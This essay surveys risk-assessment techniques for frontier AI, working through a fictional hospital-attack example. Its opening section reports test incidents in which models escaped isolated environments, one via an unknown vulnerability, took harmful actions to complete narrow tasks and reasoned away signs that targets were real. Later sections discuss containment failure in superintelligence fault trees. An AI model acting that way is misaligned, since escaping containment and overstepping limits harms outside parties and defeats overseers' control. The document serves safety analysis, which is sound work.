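None of these checks requires advanced knowledge of AI, and a team that went through the steps might well have thought of most of them. But the table was written with hindsight. A team convinced that the network was closed might have written "closed" beside the first step and moved on. The analysis would have helped only if someone had to test the connection, or if Anthropic and Irregular had compared what each believed about it. The cindynic approach looks for such disagreements, but Koessler and Schuett set it aside as somewhat similar to Delphi and much less established.

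The ten chosen techniques could also have helped here. Koessler and Schuett suggested using the fishbone method when planning evaluations, and one of their example questions was whether there would be times when nobody was checking what the model was doing. In STPA, analysts examine why a restriction such as "no internet access" might not work as intended. A developer that had followed this advice could have found the same errors without job hazard analysis. The review's mistake is therefore narrower than the incidents might suggest. Koessler and Schuett assumed that people who design safety tests would already take enough care to make the tests themselves safe.

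How often developers run these tests also matters. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that did 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing such a case, but cases like these become likely at the scale of Anthropic's testing. Setting up tests is now routine, and a small setup error can be repeated thousands of times. None of the incidents was a catastrophe in Koessler and Schuett's sense, so they don't refute the claim that no routine task could cause one. But they show that mistakes in routine tasks can let a model do real damage outside the company.

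Human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people make errors at each step of a task, has become more relevant too. Koessler and Schuett thought it best suited to routine safety-critical tasks for which data on human reliability exist. Anthropic's staff now do such work when they review training environments that automated monitors have flagged. The company found that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer.

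Records of these decisions could supply the data. Two reviewers, like the two safeguards in the hospital case, may not fail independently, so the records could also be used to measure how often the second reviewer repeats the first one's mistakes.

Better setup would not have solved everything. Anthropic also attributes the incidents to its models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task, and to reasoning that explained away signs that the targets were real. Anthropic says it has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. In a separate case at OpenAI, models used a previously unknown vulnerability to leave an isolated environment and reach the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Checking the configuration would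 probably not have prevented that.

Developers hire outside testers partly to gain an independent view, and Anthropic says its partners offer more varied scenarios than it could build alone. But when several developers use the same supplier, as in the Irregular cases, one error in the supplier's setup can affect all of them, even if their own methods differ.

### Fault trees for superintelligence

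Other researchers have chosen techniques that Koessler and Schuett rejected. In *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process* (2017), Barrett and Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute proposed fault trees and event trees for assessing the risk from an AI far more intelligent than humans. In their summary of the chapter, they say they wanted to help governments, companies, funders and researchers find the measures that reduce the risk most for the money spent. Techniques that break a risk into parts suit this purpose, because spending might change each part.

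Their model is easiest to follow in a companion paper, Barrett and Baum's *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016). It combines fault trees with influence diagrams, in which analysts mark where a decision could change an event. In the model, a catastrophe happens only if six conditions all hold. Superintelligence must be possible through an AI that repeatedly improves itself, and humans must build the AI that starts the process. Containment must fail. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe must also fail, the AI must not make its own goals safe, and nothing must deter it from acting on its unsafe goals.

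Because all six conditions must hold, preventing any one of them prevents the catastrophe, which makes it easy to see where a measure would help. But requiring six conditions can also make the risk look too small. If each has a probability of 0.5 and they are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. If they all tend to occur together, because the same carelessness or unexpected ability causes them, the probability could be as high as 50%. Barrett and Baum did not assign probabilities to the conditions, since many were highly uncertain and rigorous estimates would have required much more research.

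Koessler and Schuett object that fault and event trees may be too simple on their own to provide deep insight into catastrophic risks. They add that Barrett and Baum gave no criteria for choosing techniques, did not say which others they had considered, and covered only one scenario. The criticism of how the techniques were chosen is fair. Koessler and Schuett's list is easier to challenge because they published their reasons.

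The simplicity of fault trees matters less for a bounded problem such as a sealed test. Analysts can use a fault tree to find minimal cut sets, which are combinations of failures just enough to cause the accident. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes these as the critical failure pathways. Anthropic later admitted that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. A fault tree of the test would have had a cut set with only one failure, which engineers generally treat as a warning. The same workshop paper observes that much of the literature on catastrophic AI risk is hard to use directly for setting risk thresholds or choosing between safeguards. Without numbers, Barrett and Baum's tree has part of this problem, although it does show which conditions a safeguard would address.

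### Adapting probabilistic risk assessment

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) agree with much of the criticism of hardware techniques but draw a different conclusion. Probabilistic risk assessment combines several techniques, including fault and event trees in its traditional form, to estimate how likely and how severe accidents are. It became prominent in the Apollo space programme, and the nuclear and chemical industries also use it. In a nuclear plant, for example, engineers estimate the probability of each sequence of events that could damage the reactor core.

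Wisakanto and colleagues explain why this does not transfer directly to AI. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates, but they cannot divide a neural network this way, and they have little history of AI failures to draw on. An AI system can also fail in ways its designers never considered, and its behaviour can change with further training.

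Wisakanto and colleagues adapted the approach instead of dropping it. Assessors first go through a taxonomy of the system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting, so that they don't look only at the best-known hazards. They then trace how each could lead to harm in society, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. At each stage they document their evidence and assumptions, and use results from other methods such as benchmarks and red teaming. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card. Koessler and Schuett give companies ten separate techniques but little guidance on combining the results, which is the main purpose of Wisakanto and colleagues' method.

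They also suggest choosing methods according to what assessors know. They recommend measurement for risks that people know about and understand. For known risks that people do not understand, such as a sudden jump in capabilities, they recommend scenarios and projections. For risks that people could understand but have overlooked, they recommend monitoring, rigorous testing and a critical review of assumptions. The open internet connection fits this last category, because everyone involved knew how to check a connection but believed there was no need to.

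The sharpest disagreement with Koessler and Schuett is about numbers. Wisakanto and colleagues want quantified estimates even for unprecedented events, but in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities. Suppose assessors put the annual probability of an accident between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the resulting deaths between 100,000 and one million. Multiplying the lower ends gives 10 expected deaths a year, and multiplying the upper ends gives 1,000. Each band spans a factor of ten, so the result spans a factor of 100. A developer with a limit of 100 expected deaths a year would not know whether the risk was acceptable. But it would learn more from these bands than from two experts who both called the risk "low", because it would know that narrowing either band might settle the question.

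## What each of the ten techniques contributes

Even a rough estimate in broad bands requires someone to list the possible accidents, work out how they could happen and judge how likely they are. Each of the ten techniques that Koessler and Schuett selected helps with part of this work. All figures and details in the hospital case below are again invented.

### Scenario analysis and the fishbone method

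Scenario analysis helps a team identify risks by working forward from driving forces, meaning events or trends that could change the situation, to the risks they would create. The team chooses a few forces, combines them in every consistent way, writes a short story about how each combination could come about, and then discusses the risks in each story. If the team chooses only the two most important forces, it can set out the combinations in a small matrix.

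In the hospital case, the developer might look one year ahead. The two forces could be whether a rival releases a comparable model that anyone can download and how fast hospitals fix known weaknesses.

| | Hospitals repair weaknesses within days | Hospitals take months |
|---|---|---|
| **No comparable model to download** | Attackers find few openings and have to get past the developer's safeguards for help | Attackers find many openings, so a failed safeguard does the most damage |
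| **Comparable model to download** | Attackers have help but few openings | Attackers have help and many openings, whatever the developer does |

In the bottom right scenario, the rival's model might raise every attacker's chance of success from 0.02 to 0.05, the same level the developer's model would give them. With 200 attackers, hospitals would then suffer 10 successful attacks a year instead of 4, but the developer's own model would add none. A release decision that assumes today's baseline could therefore be out of date within months.

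Scenario analysis produces a set of stories, a list of the risks in them and some early signs to watch for, such as criminals discussing a particular downloadable model. It does not give probabilities, and IEC says there is little evidence that the long-term scenarios people explore are the ones that occur. Koessler and Schuett add that the technique gives no guidance on choosing the forces, so the result depends on who takes part. It mainly misses risks that depend on a force the team left out. Including more forces soon becomes impractical, since five forces with two states each already give 2⁵ = 32 possible stories.

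In the fishbone method, a team writes an unwanted event at the head of a diagram shaped like a fish skeleton and adds a bone for each category of cause. It then works backward, asking "why?" or "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. Factories often use categories such as machinery, methods, materials and people. For the event "a customer uses the model to lock a hospital's patient records", the developer's categories might be the model, the safeguards, customer accounts, staff and commercial pressure.

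Under "safeguards", the team might ask why the output filter let the attacker through, and find that he had split the job into forty small requests. Asking why that worked would show that the filter looks at each request separately. Asking why nobody had noticed would show that the team had tested the filter only on single requests. The last answer gives the developer something to fix this week, unlike a scenario about the market a year from now.

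The output is a diagram of causes that marks the ones the team considers most important. The categories are the main source of blind spots, because the team will miss causes that fit none of them, and IEC warns that separating causes at the start can hide interactions between categories. For example, the developer might write "few reviewers at weekends" on one bone and "customers can open several accounts" on another without noticing that an attacker could exploit both at once. Koessler and Schuett also caution that the diagram may only organize what people already know if they have thought about the question for a long time.

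### Typologies and taxonomies

Typologies and taxonomies divide risks into categories. People derive typologies from concepts and taxonomies from data, though in practice they often mix the two. A team collects the risks it already knows about, sorts them and looks for gaps.

Koessler and Schuett describe a typology by Google DeepMind researchers that sorts published accounts of how AI could accidentally cause an existential catastrophe. It classifies each account by whether the flaw is in the goal that developers specified, in what the AI learned, or in both, and by whether the catastrophe results from an AI seeking power or from several systems interacting. Two of the six combinations had no published account. These combinations may be impossible, or nobody may have thought about them, so somebody has to find out which.

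The hospital developer could make a grid with four kinds of actor (a criminal customer, a thief with a copy of the model, the model itself during a test, and a well-meaning user) and three routes to the hospital (its network, its staff and its software suppliers). The developer would immediately find examples for the cell that pairs criminals with the network. The cell for well-meaning users and software suppliers might stay empty until someone suggests a contractor who uses the model to write scheduling software for hospitals and doesn't notice a serious weakness in the code. A filter that looks for malicious requests would not help, because the contractor has no bad intentions.

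Creating a good classification takes a lot of work. Google DeepMind's taxonomy of risks from language models, for example, had 23 authors. Koessler and Schuett nevertheless recommend that companies keep at least two complementary typologies of catastrophic risks and several taxonomies for each source of risk, because any single one will probably miss something. They suggest reviewing these classifications every three or six months.

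The main weakness of a risk taxonomy is that it can leave out hazards, and the omission can spread to other techniques. Koessler and Schuett suggest using taxonomies to supply the driving forces for scenarios, the cause categories for a fishbone diagram and the questions for a checklist. This saves time, but if the taxonomy omits software suppliers, all four exercises could miss them. A developer that wants several independent chances of finding a hazard should let at least one team start without the shared categories.

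### Causal mapping

In causal mapping, a group writes down events related to a problem, clusters similar ones and draws arrows to show how each event influences others. The group then looks for events with many connections and for feedback loops, in which an event eventually makes itself more or less likely. A causal map can therefore show interactions that a fishbone diagram leaves out.

For the hospital case, the group might draw this loop. A successful attack gets into the news, so more criminals try the same thing. The developer's abuse team receives more reports and takes longer to read each one. Accounts stay open longer, so more attacks succeed.

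The formula misses this loop because it treats the number of attackers and the share that safeguards stop as separate inputs. With 200 attackers and safeguards that stop 90%, the model adds 0.6 successful attacks a year. If the number of attackers doubled and nothing else changed, it would add 1.2. But if the extra attackers also overloaded the abuse team and the share stopped fell to 80%, it would add 2.4 (400 × 0.2 × 0.03), four times the original figure.

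The map contains no such numbers. It gives analysts a reason to calculate them, but they need another technique to estimate how quickly the abuse team would fall behind. The map is also limited to what the group's members know, so it may omit the loop above if nobody from the abuse team attends.

Koessler and Schuett call causal mapping relatively simple and not very time-consuming, but the IEC says the process is not easy to learn, because a facilitator has to manage both the map and the group. Software makes this easier and lets people contribute anonymously and from different places. Koessler and Schuett suggest that this could help experts from competing companies work on the same map.

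### The Delphi technique

In a Delphi survey, experts give estimates with reasons, and an organiser shares both anonymously with the group. The experts then revise their answers until they agree or stop changing them, usually after two to four rounds.

Suppose the developer asks five security experts how many people will attempt a serious attack on a hospital in the year after release. These are their invented answers:

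| Expert | First round | Reason | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | Counts only members of groups that police have identified | 180 |
| B | 150 | Extends the trend in reported attacks | 200 |
| C | 200 | Adds attacks that hospitals kept quiet | 240 |
| D | 250 | Adds more unreported attacks, and notes that some people work for several groups | 300 |
| E | 900 | Counts everyone who rents attack tools, and expects the model to attract newcomers | 800 |

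After the first round, expert A realises that the others' estimates include people who rent tools, and raises their own. Expert E lowers theirs slightly after reading D's point about counting the same person twice. The median rises from 200 to 240, and the gap between the lowest and highest answers shrinks from 820 to 620.

If safeguards stop 90% of attackers from getting help, the median of 240 gives 240 × 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.72 added attacks a year. Expert E's estimate gives 2.4. Readers given only the median would miss this difference, and IEC notes that someone who sticks to an unusual answer may have important information. Even 2.4 would be too low if many of the people E counts are newcomers, because every successful attack by a newcomer is an added one.

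Koessler and Schuett cite a 1999 review by Rowe and Wright, which found that Delphi is usually more accurate for known quantities and near-term forecasts than the average of individual judgements or an unstructured group discussion. Its accuracy may depend heavily on how much detail the experts exchange between rounds, how well they know the subject and how good they are at forecasting. A developer that circulates only the median could therefore lose much of the benefit.

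For long-term forecasts, Koessler and Schuett found only one study, which Parente and Anderson-Parente published in 2011. Participants judged whether 18 scenarios about the mental health profession in the United States would come true over 30 years. They were right about 14, and for those they predicted the timing to within about one to five years. Coin tosses would get at least 14 right only about 1.5% of the time if the scenarios were independent, but someone who answered "yes" to everything would have scored just as well as the participants if 14 of the scenarios had come true. The study also concerns a single profession with a long history, so it gives little support for forecasts about AI systems that nobody has used before.

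Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI asked professional forecasters about the effects of the launch, and they predicted that a delay would reduce competitive pressure. Koessler and Schuett suggest that a Delphi survey could have produced probabilities for specific events, such as a competitor releasing a similar model. They strongly recommend the technique for estimating the likelihood of key risks.

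The technique's main weakness is that it can miss an error the experts share. If all five rely on the same report, and the report counts only half of all attacks, their answers may converge on the wrong number. The technique also covers only the questions the organiser asks. Outside experts can reduce the risk of shared errors, but they may need confidential information about the model that the developer is reluctant to share. A full survey can take from days to months.

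### Cross-impact analysis

In cross-impact analysis, experts first estimate the probability of each event by itself. For each pair of events, they then estimate how likely one is if the other happens.

Take two events that could occur in the year after release. *A* is a rival offering a comparable model for download, and *B* is a criminal group starting to sell AI-assisted attacks on hospitals. An expert gives *P*(*A*) = 0.3, *P*(*B*) = 0.4 and *P*(*B* | *A*) = 0.7, where the last figure is the probability of *B* if *A* happens. The probability of *B* if *A* does not happen follows from the others:

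*P*(*B* | not *A*) = (0.4 − 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.7 ≈ 0.27.

If the expert had said 0.4 instead, the answers would conflict, since together they would imply that *P*(*B*) is 0.49. Making experts resolve such conflicts may improve their forecasts. The estimates also show how much the connection between the events matters. The chance that both happen is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, but an analyst who assumed independence would calculate 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

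With more events, analysts use simulation software, which produces a map of the strongest connections and a list of scenarios. They can then change one estimate and rerun the simulation to see how much the result depends on it. In a 2023 study that Koessler and Schuett describe, Kilian and colleagues used this approach to generate four clusters of possible futures for AI, each with different risks.

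Each of *n* events can depend on the *n* − 1 others, so experts need to make *n*(*n* − 1) conditional estimates, or 90 for the ten events in IEC's example. IEC adds that many experts drop out of such studies. Koessler and Schuett looked for empirical studies of the technique's accuracy and found none.

The main blind spot is events that nobody put on the list, because they have no effect on the result. A developer can also mistake a conditional probability for a causal effect. For example, high demand for AI may make a rival more likely to release its model (*A*) and criminals more active (*B*) in the same year. *P*(*B* | *A*) would then be high even if the release did nothing to help the criminals. To learn what its own release would change, the developer has to ask the experts about that effect directly.

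### Bow tie analysis

In a bow tie diagram, preventive safeguards sit on the left, between the causes and the unwanted event. Reactive safeguards, which limit the damage, sit on the right, between the event and its consequences. The team then lists on the diagram anything that could make a safeguard fail.

In the hospital case, the central event could be "an attacker breaks into a hospital's network with the model's help". The table describes the diagram from left to right.

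| Part of the diagram | Path | Safeguards on the path | What could defeat them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A criminal opens an account under a false name | Identity check, refusal training, output filter | Splitting the job into small, innocent-looking requests |
| Cause | A criminal takes over the account of a security firm | Two-step login, alerts about unusual use | The firm's normal work looks much like an attack |
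| Cause | A thief copies the model | Encrypted files, strict limits on staff access | An employee helps the thief |
| Consequence | The attacker locks patient records | Offline backups | Nobody has tested whether the backups work |
| Consequence | The attack spreads to other hospitals | Warnings from the developer, separated networks | The abuse team does not know whom to call |

Fuller versions also include safeguards against these failures. For example, the team could check whole conversations for requests split across messages, or agree on emergency contacts with hospitals. Underneath, the team lists the routine work that keeps safeguards effective, such as testing the filter weekly.

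The output is a one-page diagram of the safeguards and the gaps between them. Here it shows that the developer has put most of its effort into the first path. On the path that starts with a theft, the developer can prevent the attack only before the thief leaves with the files, because the stolen copy runs without the filter. Hospitals control most of the safeguards on the right, so the developer may want to check its assumptions about backups. Koessler and Schuett warn that companies need to protect such diagrams carefully, because the gaps would be just as useful to an attacker.

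A bow tie cannot show that two causes must occur together. Suppose the security firm's account is only dangerous if a criminal takes it over while no reviewer is on duty. If the takeover has a probability of 10%, the absence of a reviewer has a probability of 5%, and the two are independent, the probability of both is 0.5%. But if the team drew them as separate lines, each leading to the event by itself, anyone calculating from the diagram would get 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 14.5%, which is 29 times the correct figure. IEC therefore says that fault trees, event trees or layers of protection analysis are often better for calculation. Koessler and Schuett still recommend starting with a bow tie, because it is quick, and using STPA for the complex parts.

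### System-theoretic process analysis

STPA treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, which can happen even when no part of the system breaks. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes four stages. Analysts first identify losses and the hazards that could lead to them, then model who controls what, find control actions that could be unsafe, and work out why those actions might occur. A developer can use STPA early enough to influence a system's design, or on a system already in use.

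**Losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome that people want to avoid. In the hospital case, the loss is harm to patients after an attacker uses the model to disrupt their hospital. The system under analysis includes only things the developer has some control over, such as its model, accounts and staff. Attackers and hospitals are part of the environment.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines a hazard in STPA as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the environment. The developer might write down two:

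- A person who is planning an attack can get substantial help from the model.
- An account stays open after the developer has received a credible report that its owner is attacking a hospital.

Inverting a hazard gives a constraint that the system must satisfy. For the second hazard, the constraint is that the developer must close an account promptly after a credible report. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* gives a more general constraint, that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy.

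Next, the analysts draw the control structure, which shows the controllers, their control actions and the information they get back. Controllers can be people, teams, programs or AI agents. At this developer, a release committee decides which kinds of customer may use the model and how strict their filters must be. An access team applies these rules when it grants or withdraws accounts. An abuse team reads reports from hospitals, researchers and automated monitors, and can suspend an account. It sends the access team a monthly count of confirmed misuse, and the access team passes a summary to the committee.

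Each controller acts on its own understanding of the system, which analysts call its process model. The access team never sees what customers do, so its process model depends on the monthly count.

**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts then ask how each action could be dangerous, including when someone fails to take it.

| How the action becomes unsafe | Granting access | Suspending an account |
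|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | Hospital security staff cannot use the model to find their own weaknesses | The abuse team leaves an account open after a credible report |
| Someone takes it in the wrong situation | The access team admits a customer whose identity it has not confirmed | The abuse team cuts off a hospital's defenders during an attack |
| The timing or order is wrong | A customer gets access before the filter is active | The suspension comes three days after the report |
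| It lasts too long or stops too soon | Temporary access for a trial never ends | The account reopens automatically before anyone has read the report |

A team could easily overlook some of these in a diagram of barriers against attackers. A bow tie encourages the team to add safeguards, while this table also includes the harm a safeguard can do, such as cutting off the hospital's defenders.

**Causes.** Finally, the analysts work out why each unsafe action could happen. For example, the suspension could come three days late because the abuse team has too many reports to read at once and leaves those about vetted customers until last. It assumes that the access team checks these customers carefully. But the access team has recently relaxed its checks after seeing very few confirmed cases of misuse by vetted customers. The number is low partly because the abuse team has not yet read the reports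 about them.

Each team follows its instructions, and the software works as its designers intended. The danger comes from the way each team relies on the other. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also makes the general point that a loss can occur even when every component in a control loop operates properly. A technique for finding how each component might fail could easily miss this problem. To reduce the danger, the developer could require someone to read every report of an attack in progress within an hour, whoever the customer is. It could also give the access team the number of unread reports along with the confirmed cases.

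STPA produces a long table of unsafe actions and their causes, from which the developer can derive new constraints, but the table does not include their likelihoods. STPA also depends on an accurate control structure. If managers describe the official procedure and the abuse team has been using a different one for months, the analysis will cover the wrong procedure. Because attackers and hospitals are outside the system, STPA is of little use for estimating how many people will attempt an attack.

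Koessler and Schuett think STPA is probably more useful for keeping AI systems under control than for giving them the right goals. They note that there is no standardised way of using it. STPA's inventors claim it finds more causes than other techniques, but a textbook Koessler and Schuett cite suggests it may find different ones instead.

### Checklists

A checklist is a list of questions that staff answer whenever a certain situation arises. To use one for risk evaluation, a company adds rules about what to do with the answers, such as "if the customer refuses to give a reason, consult the risk team". IEC rates checklists as applicable only to identifying risk, but Koessler and Schuett also use them for risk evaluation.

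They are most useful for small decisions that people make often. Suppose the access team approves 12,000 vetted customers a year, and each approval has a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting in someone who plans to attack a hospital. No single approval would justify a workshop. Over a year, however, the chance of at least one such mistake is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^12,000 ≈ 70%.

The access team could answer four questions before each approval:

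- Has someone confirmed the customer's identity through contact details that the customer did not supply?
- Does the stated purpose require the weaker filter?
- Has the abuse team received any reports about this customer, including unread ones?
- Is there anything unusual about this request?

The output is a decision to approve the request, reject it or send it to someone more senior, together with a record of the answers. The last question lets staff mention anything the other questions do not cover. But open questions take more knowledge and time to answer, so the developer has to balance them against ease of use.

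The main weakness of checklists is still that they can miss new kinds of danger. Staff may also tick the boxes without thinking, particularly if they find the list a burden. Koessler and Schuett recommend keeping checklists short and explaining their purpose. They also suggest starting with existing ones, such as Hendrycks and Mazeika's, which helps researchers judge whether a project would increase or reduce existential risk.

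### Risk matrices

To use a risk matrix, a team rates each risk for consequence and likelihood, usually on scales of three to five points, and places it in the corresponding cell. Each cell has a priority, which the company can link to a rule, such as "the board must approve any release with a risk in this cell". The matrix lets managers see many risks on one page and decide which need attention first.

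The developer has to state a period for the likelihood scale, such as one year, and decide how much weight to give to rare disasters. Koessler and Schuett suggest adding "global" as the highest level of consequence and giving consequence more weight than likelihood. An attack that closes every hospital in a region could then rank above frequent attacks that delay appointments for a morning.

Because these scales are ordinal, adding the ratings can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose the developer is comparing two safeguard plans. The first leaves one hazard with a consequence rating of 4 and another with a rating of 1, for a total of 5. The second leaves two hazards with ratings of 3, for a total of 6. The first plan seems safer. But suppose the four levels stand for about 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths, and that all the hazards are equally likely:

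| Plan | Ratings | Sum of ratings | Deaths if both events happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 and 1 | 5 | 1,001 |
| Second | 3 and 3 | 6 | 200 |

The first plan leaves a possible death toll five times as high. If the developer knows roughly how many deaths each level represents, it should add those numbers. Otherwise, the total has no clear meaning. The same applies to priorities, and IEC notes that nobody can say how many low risks equal a medium one.

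A partial exception applies when each step on both scales is ten times the previous one, as IEC says it generally should be. Adding the consequence and likelihood ratings of a single hazard is then like multiplying the quantities behind them, because log(*p* × *c*) = log *p* + log *c*, so the sum gives a rough ranking by expected harm. The developer still cannot add up the scores of different hazards, and two hazards with the same score can differ greatly because each level covers a wide range.

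Ratings also depend on how narrowly people describe a risk. Suppose "a criminal uses the model to attack a hospital" has a probability of 1 in 10 a year. If the team splits it into ten methods of attack, each with a probability of about 1 in 100, every entry rates one step lower on a tenfold scale. All ten may then fall below the level that requires action, even though hospitals are no safer. This effect and unidentified hazards are the most serious blind spots of a risk matrix. A developer can reduce the effect of splitting by deciding how detailed the entries should be before anyone rates them.

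When likelihood is too uncertain to rate, Koessler and Schuett suggest rating vulnerability instead, meaning how easily the system could come to harm. The team rates vulnerability "high", "medium" or "low" based mainly on which safeguards exist and how well they work, using results from a bow tie analysis or STPA. It may also consider how quickly the harm would develop. For example, a developer may not know how likely its model is to be stolen, but it knows that a thief could use the copy without the output filter. It could rate its vulnerability to theft as high and protect the model files better.

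This option avoids guessing likelihood, but it leaves out how much effort attackers are making. A weakness that nobody wants to exploit gets the same rating as one that criminals test every day. Vulnerability is therefore better for deciding where to add safeguards than for deciding whether a release is acceptable. Koessler and Schuett also say that companies can weight several criteria and combine them into a single vulnerability score. If the criteria are only rated with words such as "high" and "low", this again raises the problem of doing arithmetic on ordinal scales.

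### The techniques compared

The effort ratings in the table below come from IEC, except the one for STPA, which the standard omits. The STPA rating and the note on creating a taxonomy are based on Koessler and Schuett.

| Technique | Function | Direction of reasoning | Main input | Effort | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis | What could go wrong? | Forward from driving forces | Trends and participants' knowledge | Low to medium | Hazards that depend on forces the team left out |
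| Fishbone method | What could go wrong, and why? | Backward from one event | A defined event and categories of cause | Low | Causes outside the categories, and interactions between them |
| Typologies and taxonomies | What could go wrong? | Across categories, looking for gaps | Known risks, concepts and data | Low to medium to use, high to create | Hazards that fit no category |
| Causal mapping | Why could it happen? | In both directions, including loops | People with different knowledge of the problem | Medium | Influences that no participant knows about |
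| Delphi | How likely is it? | From separate judgements towards agreement | Precise questions and suitable experts | Medium | Errors that the experts share |
| Cross-impact analysis | How likely are events in combination? | From pairs of events to scenarios | Many conditional probabilities | Medium to high | Events missing from the list, and unlikely combinations |
| Bow tie | Where are the safeguards, and what could defeat them? | Backward to causes and forward to consequences | A defined event and a list of safeguards | Low | Causes that must occur together |
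| STPA | How could control fail? | Backward from losses to control actions and their causes | An accurate account of who controls what | High | Anything outside the system or missing from the control structure |
| Checklists | Is this routine decision acceptable? | From fixed questions to a decision | Past experience or an existing taxonomy | Low to medium | Dangers the authors did not foresee |
| Risk matrices | Which risks need action first? | From ratings to priorities | Identified risks, with estimates of consequence and likelihood or vulnerability | Low | The combined effect of many small risks |

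## When two techniques are near-duplicates

Two techniques are near-duplicates when they have the same function and largely the same blind spots. A developer that uses both will probably miss the same hazards twice. Scenario analysis, the fishbone method and taxonomies all help to identify what could go wrong, but they are near-duplicates only if their blind spots also largely overlap.

Techniques can share a function without being near-duplicates. In the hospital case, a scenario team might notice that a rival's downloadable model would help attackers whatever the developer does, while a fishbone team is more likely to notice that the output filter checks each request separately. Techniques that miss the same risks can also do different jobs. A fishbone diagram and a risk matrix may both leave out attacks through software suppliers, but the developer uses the diagram to find causes and the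 matrix to set priorities.

To test whether two techniques are near-duplicates, a developer can try to name a hazard that one would probably miss and the other would find. If several people try and none can think of one, the developer should probably spend its time on something other than the second technique. The test depends on people's imagination, but it is more informative than comparing the techniques' names.

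### Names, parts and shared sources

A technique's name is not a reliable guide to whether it duplicates another. "Fishbone method", "Ishikawa analysis" and "cause-and-effect diagram" all name one technique, while "red teaming" covers at least two. *Evidential variety and mixed methods research in social science* (2023) argues that researchers who want to establish causes need variety of evidence rather than variety of data or methods. Similarly, a developer could hold a workshop, send out a survey and conduct interviews, and still have only one line of evidence if it asked the same security staff the same question each time.

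One technique can also contain another. A bow tie has a fault tree as its left half and an event tree as its right half. Koessler and Schuett describe cause-consequence analysis as a combination of the two trees, and layers of protection analysis as a simplified event tree that follows a single cause-consequence pair. But a team that draws the larger diagram may not do all the work of the smaller one. Suppose an attacker has locked a hospital's records, the backups fail in 30% of such cases, and the hospital then fails to move its urgent patients in 40% of those. An event tree gives a 12% chance that urgent patients are stuck in a hospital without records. Most bow ties would show the backups and the transfers as two safeguards on a line, without figures.

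Techniques with different functions can still share errors if they use the same input. If a developer uses the same five experts for a Delphi survey and a cross-impact analysis, an error that all five share will distort both results. The two techniques aren't near-duplicates, but agreement between their results would be weak evidence that either is correct. Replacing one with a third technique would not help unless the developer also found other experts.

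*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) gives an everyday example of the difference between diversity and repetition. Someone who has done a long calculation can repeat it exactly or ask a colleague to check it. The colleague's check is more useful because they will probably make different mistakes.

### Twenty techniques rejected for similarity

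The rule of keeping only one of several similar techniques explains many of Koessler and Schuett's rejections. Of the 35 techniques in their appendix, they rejected 20 at least partly because the technique resembles, overlaps with or forms part of another. They state this reason directly for 17 of them. For the other three, cause-consequence analysis, master logic diagrams (a relative of fault trees) and layers of protection analysis, they refer back to their reasons for rejecting event trees or fault trees.

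| What Koessler and Schuett preferred | Techniques they rejected at least partly for similarity |
|---|---|
| Delphi | Nominal group technique, cindynic approach |
| Fishbone method | What-if analysis, structured what-if technique |
| Fishbone method and bow tie | Failure modes and effects analysis, HAZOP, fault trees, master logic diagrams |
| Scenario analysis and bow tie | Event trees, layers of protection analysis |
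| Fishbone method, scenario analysis and bow tie | Cause-consequence analysis |
| Cross-impact analysis | Bayesian networks, Monte Carlo simulation |
| Causal mapping and cross-impact analysis | Influence diagrams |
| Risk matrices | Risk indices, ALARP, frequency-number diagrams |
| No single technique | Brainstorming, interviews, surveys |

Eight of the 20 techniques also met one of the review's four stated grounds for exclusion, usually because they came from hardware engineering. Similarity was the main reason for excluding the other 12, so it shaped the shortlist about as much as any of the stated grounds did.

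Koessler and Schuett give brief reasons for rejecting techniques and rarely consider what each technique would miss. They reject risk indices and ALARP with the same comment, that they are similar to risk matrices, "which are more common". Popularity is a reasonable way to choose between two similar techniques, but it doesn't show that they are similar. They exclude interviews because they resemble surveys and often take longer, and they exclude surveys because many other techniques include them, so neither is on the shortlist in its own right.

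Some of the stated differences could count in favour of the rejected technique. One reason given for preferring the fishbone method to the structured what-if technique is that it does not tie the team to a fixed set of prompts. This gives the team more freedom, but a prompt such as "timing" can make people consider holidays, which they would otherwise have skipped.

### Four hard pairs

Fault trees and fishbone diagrams look alike because in both cases a team starts from an unwanted event and works backwards. If the same people draw both, they will probably list much the same causes. The difference is that a fault tree also records how the causes combine. Suppose an attacker can get the model's help either by passing the identity check and then the output filter, or by stealing the model. The check fails against 20% of attackers, the filter against 25%, and 1% manage a theft. If these are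 independent, the share of attackers who get help is

1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.25) × (1 − 0.01) ≈ 6%.

A fishbone diagram would show the same three failures on separate bones, but nobody could calculate the 6% from it. "Commercial pressure" fits much better on a fishbone, because every event in a fault tree either happens or does not. The two techniques are near-duplicates if the developer only wants a list of causes, but not if it needs a probability.

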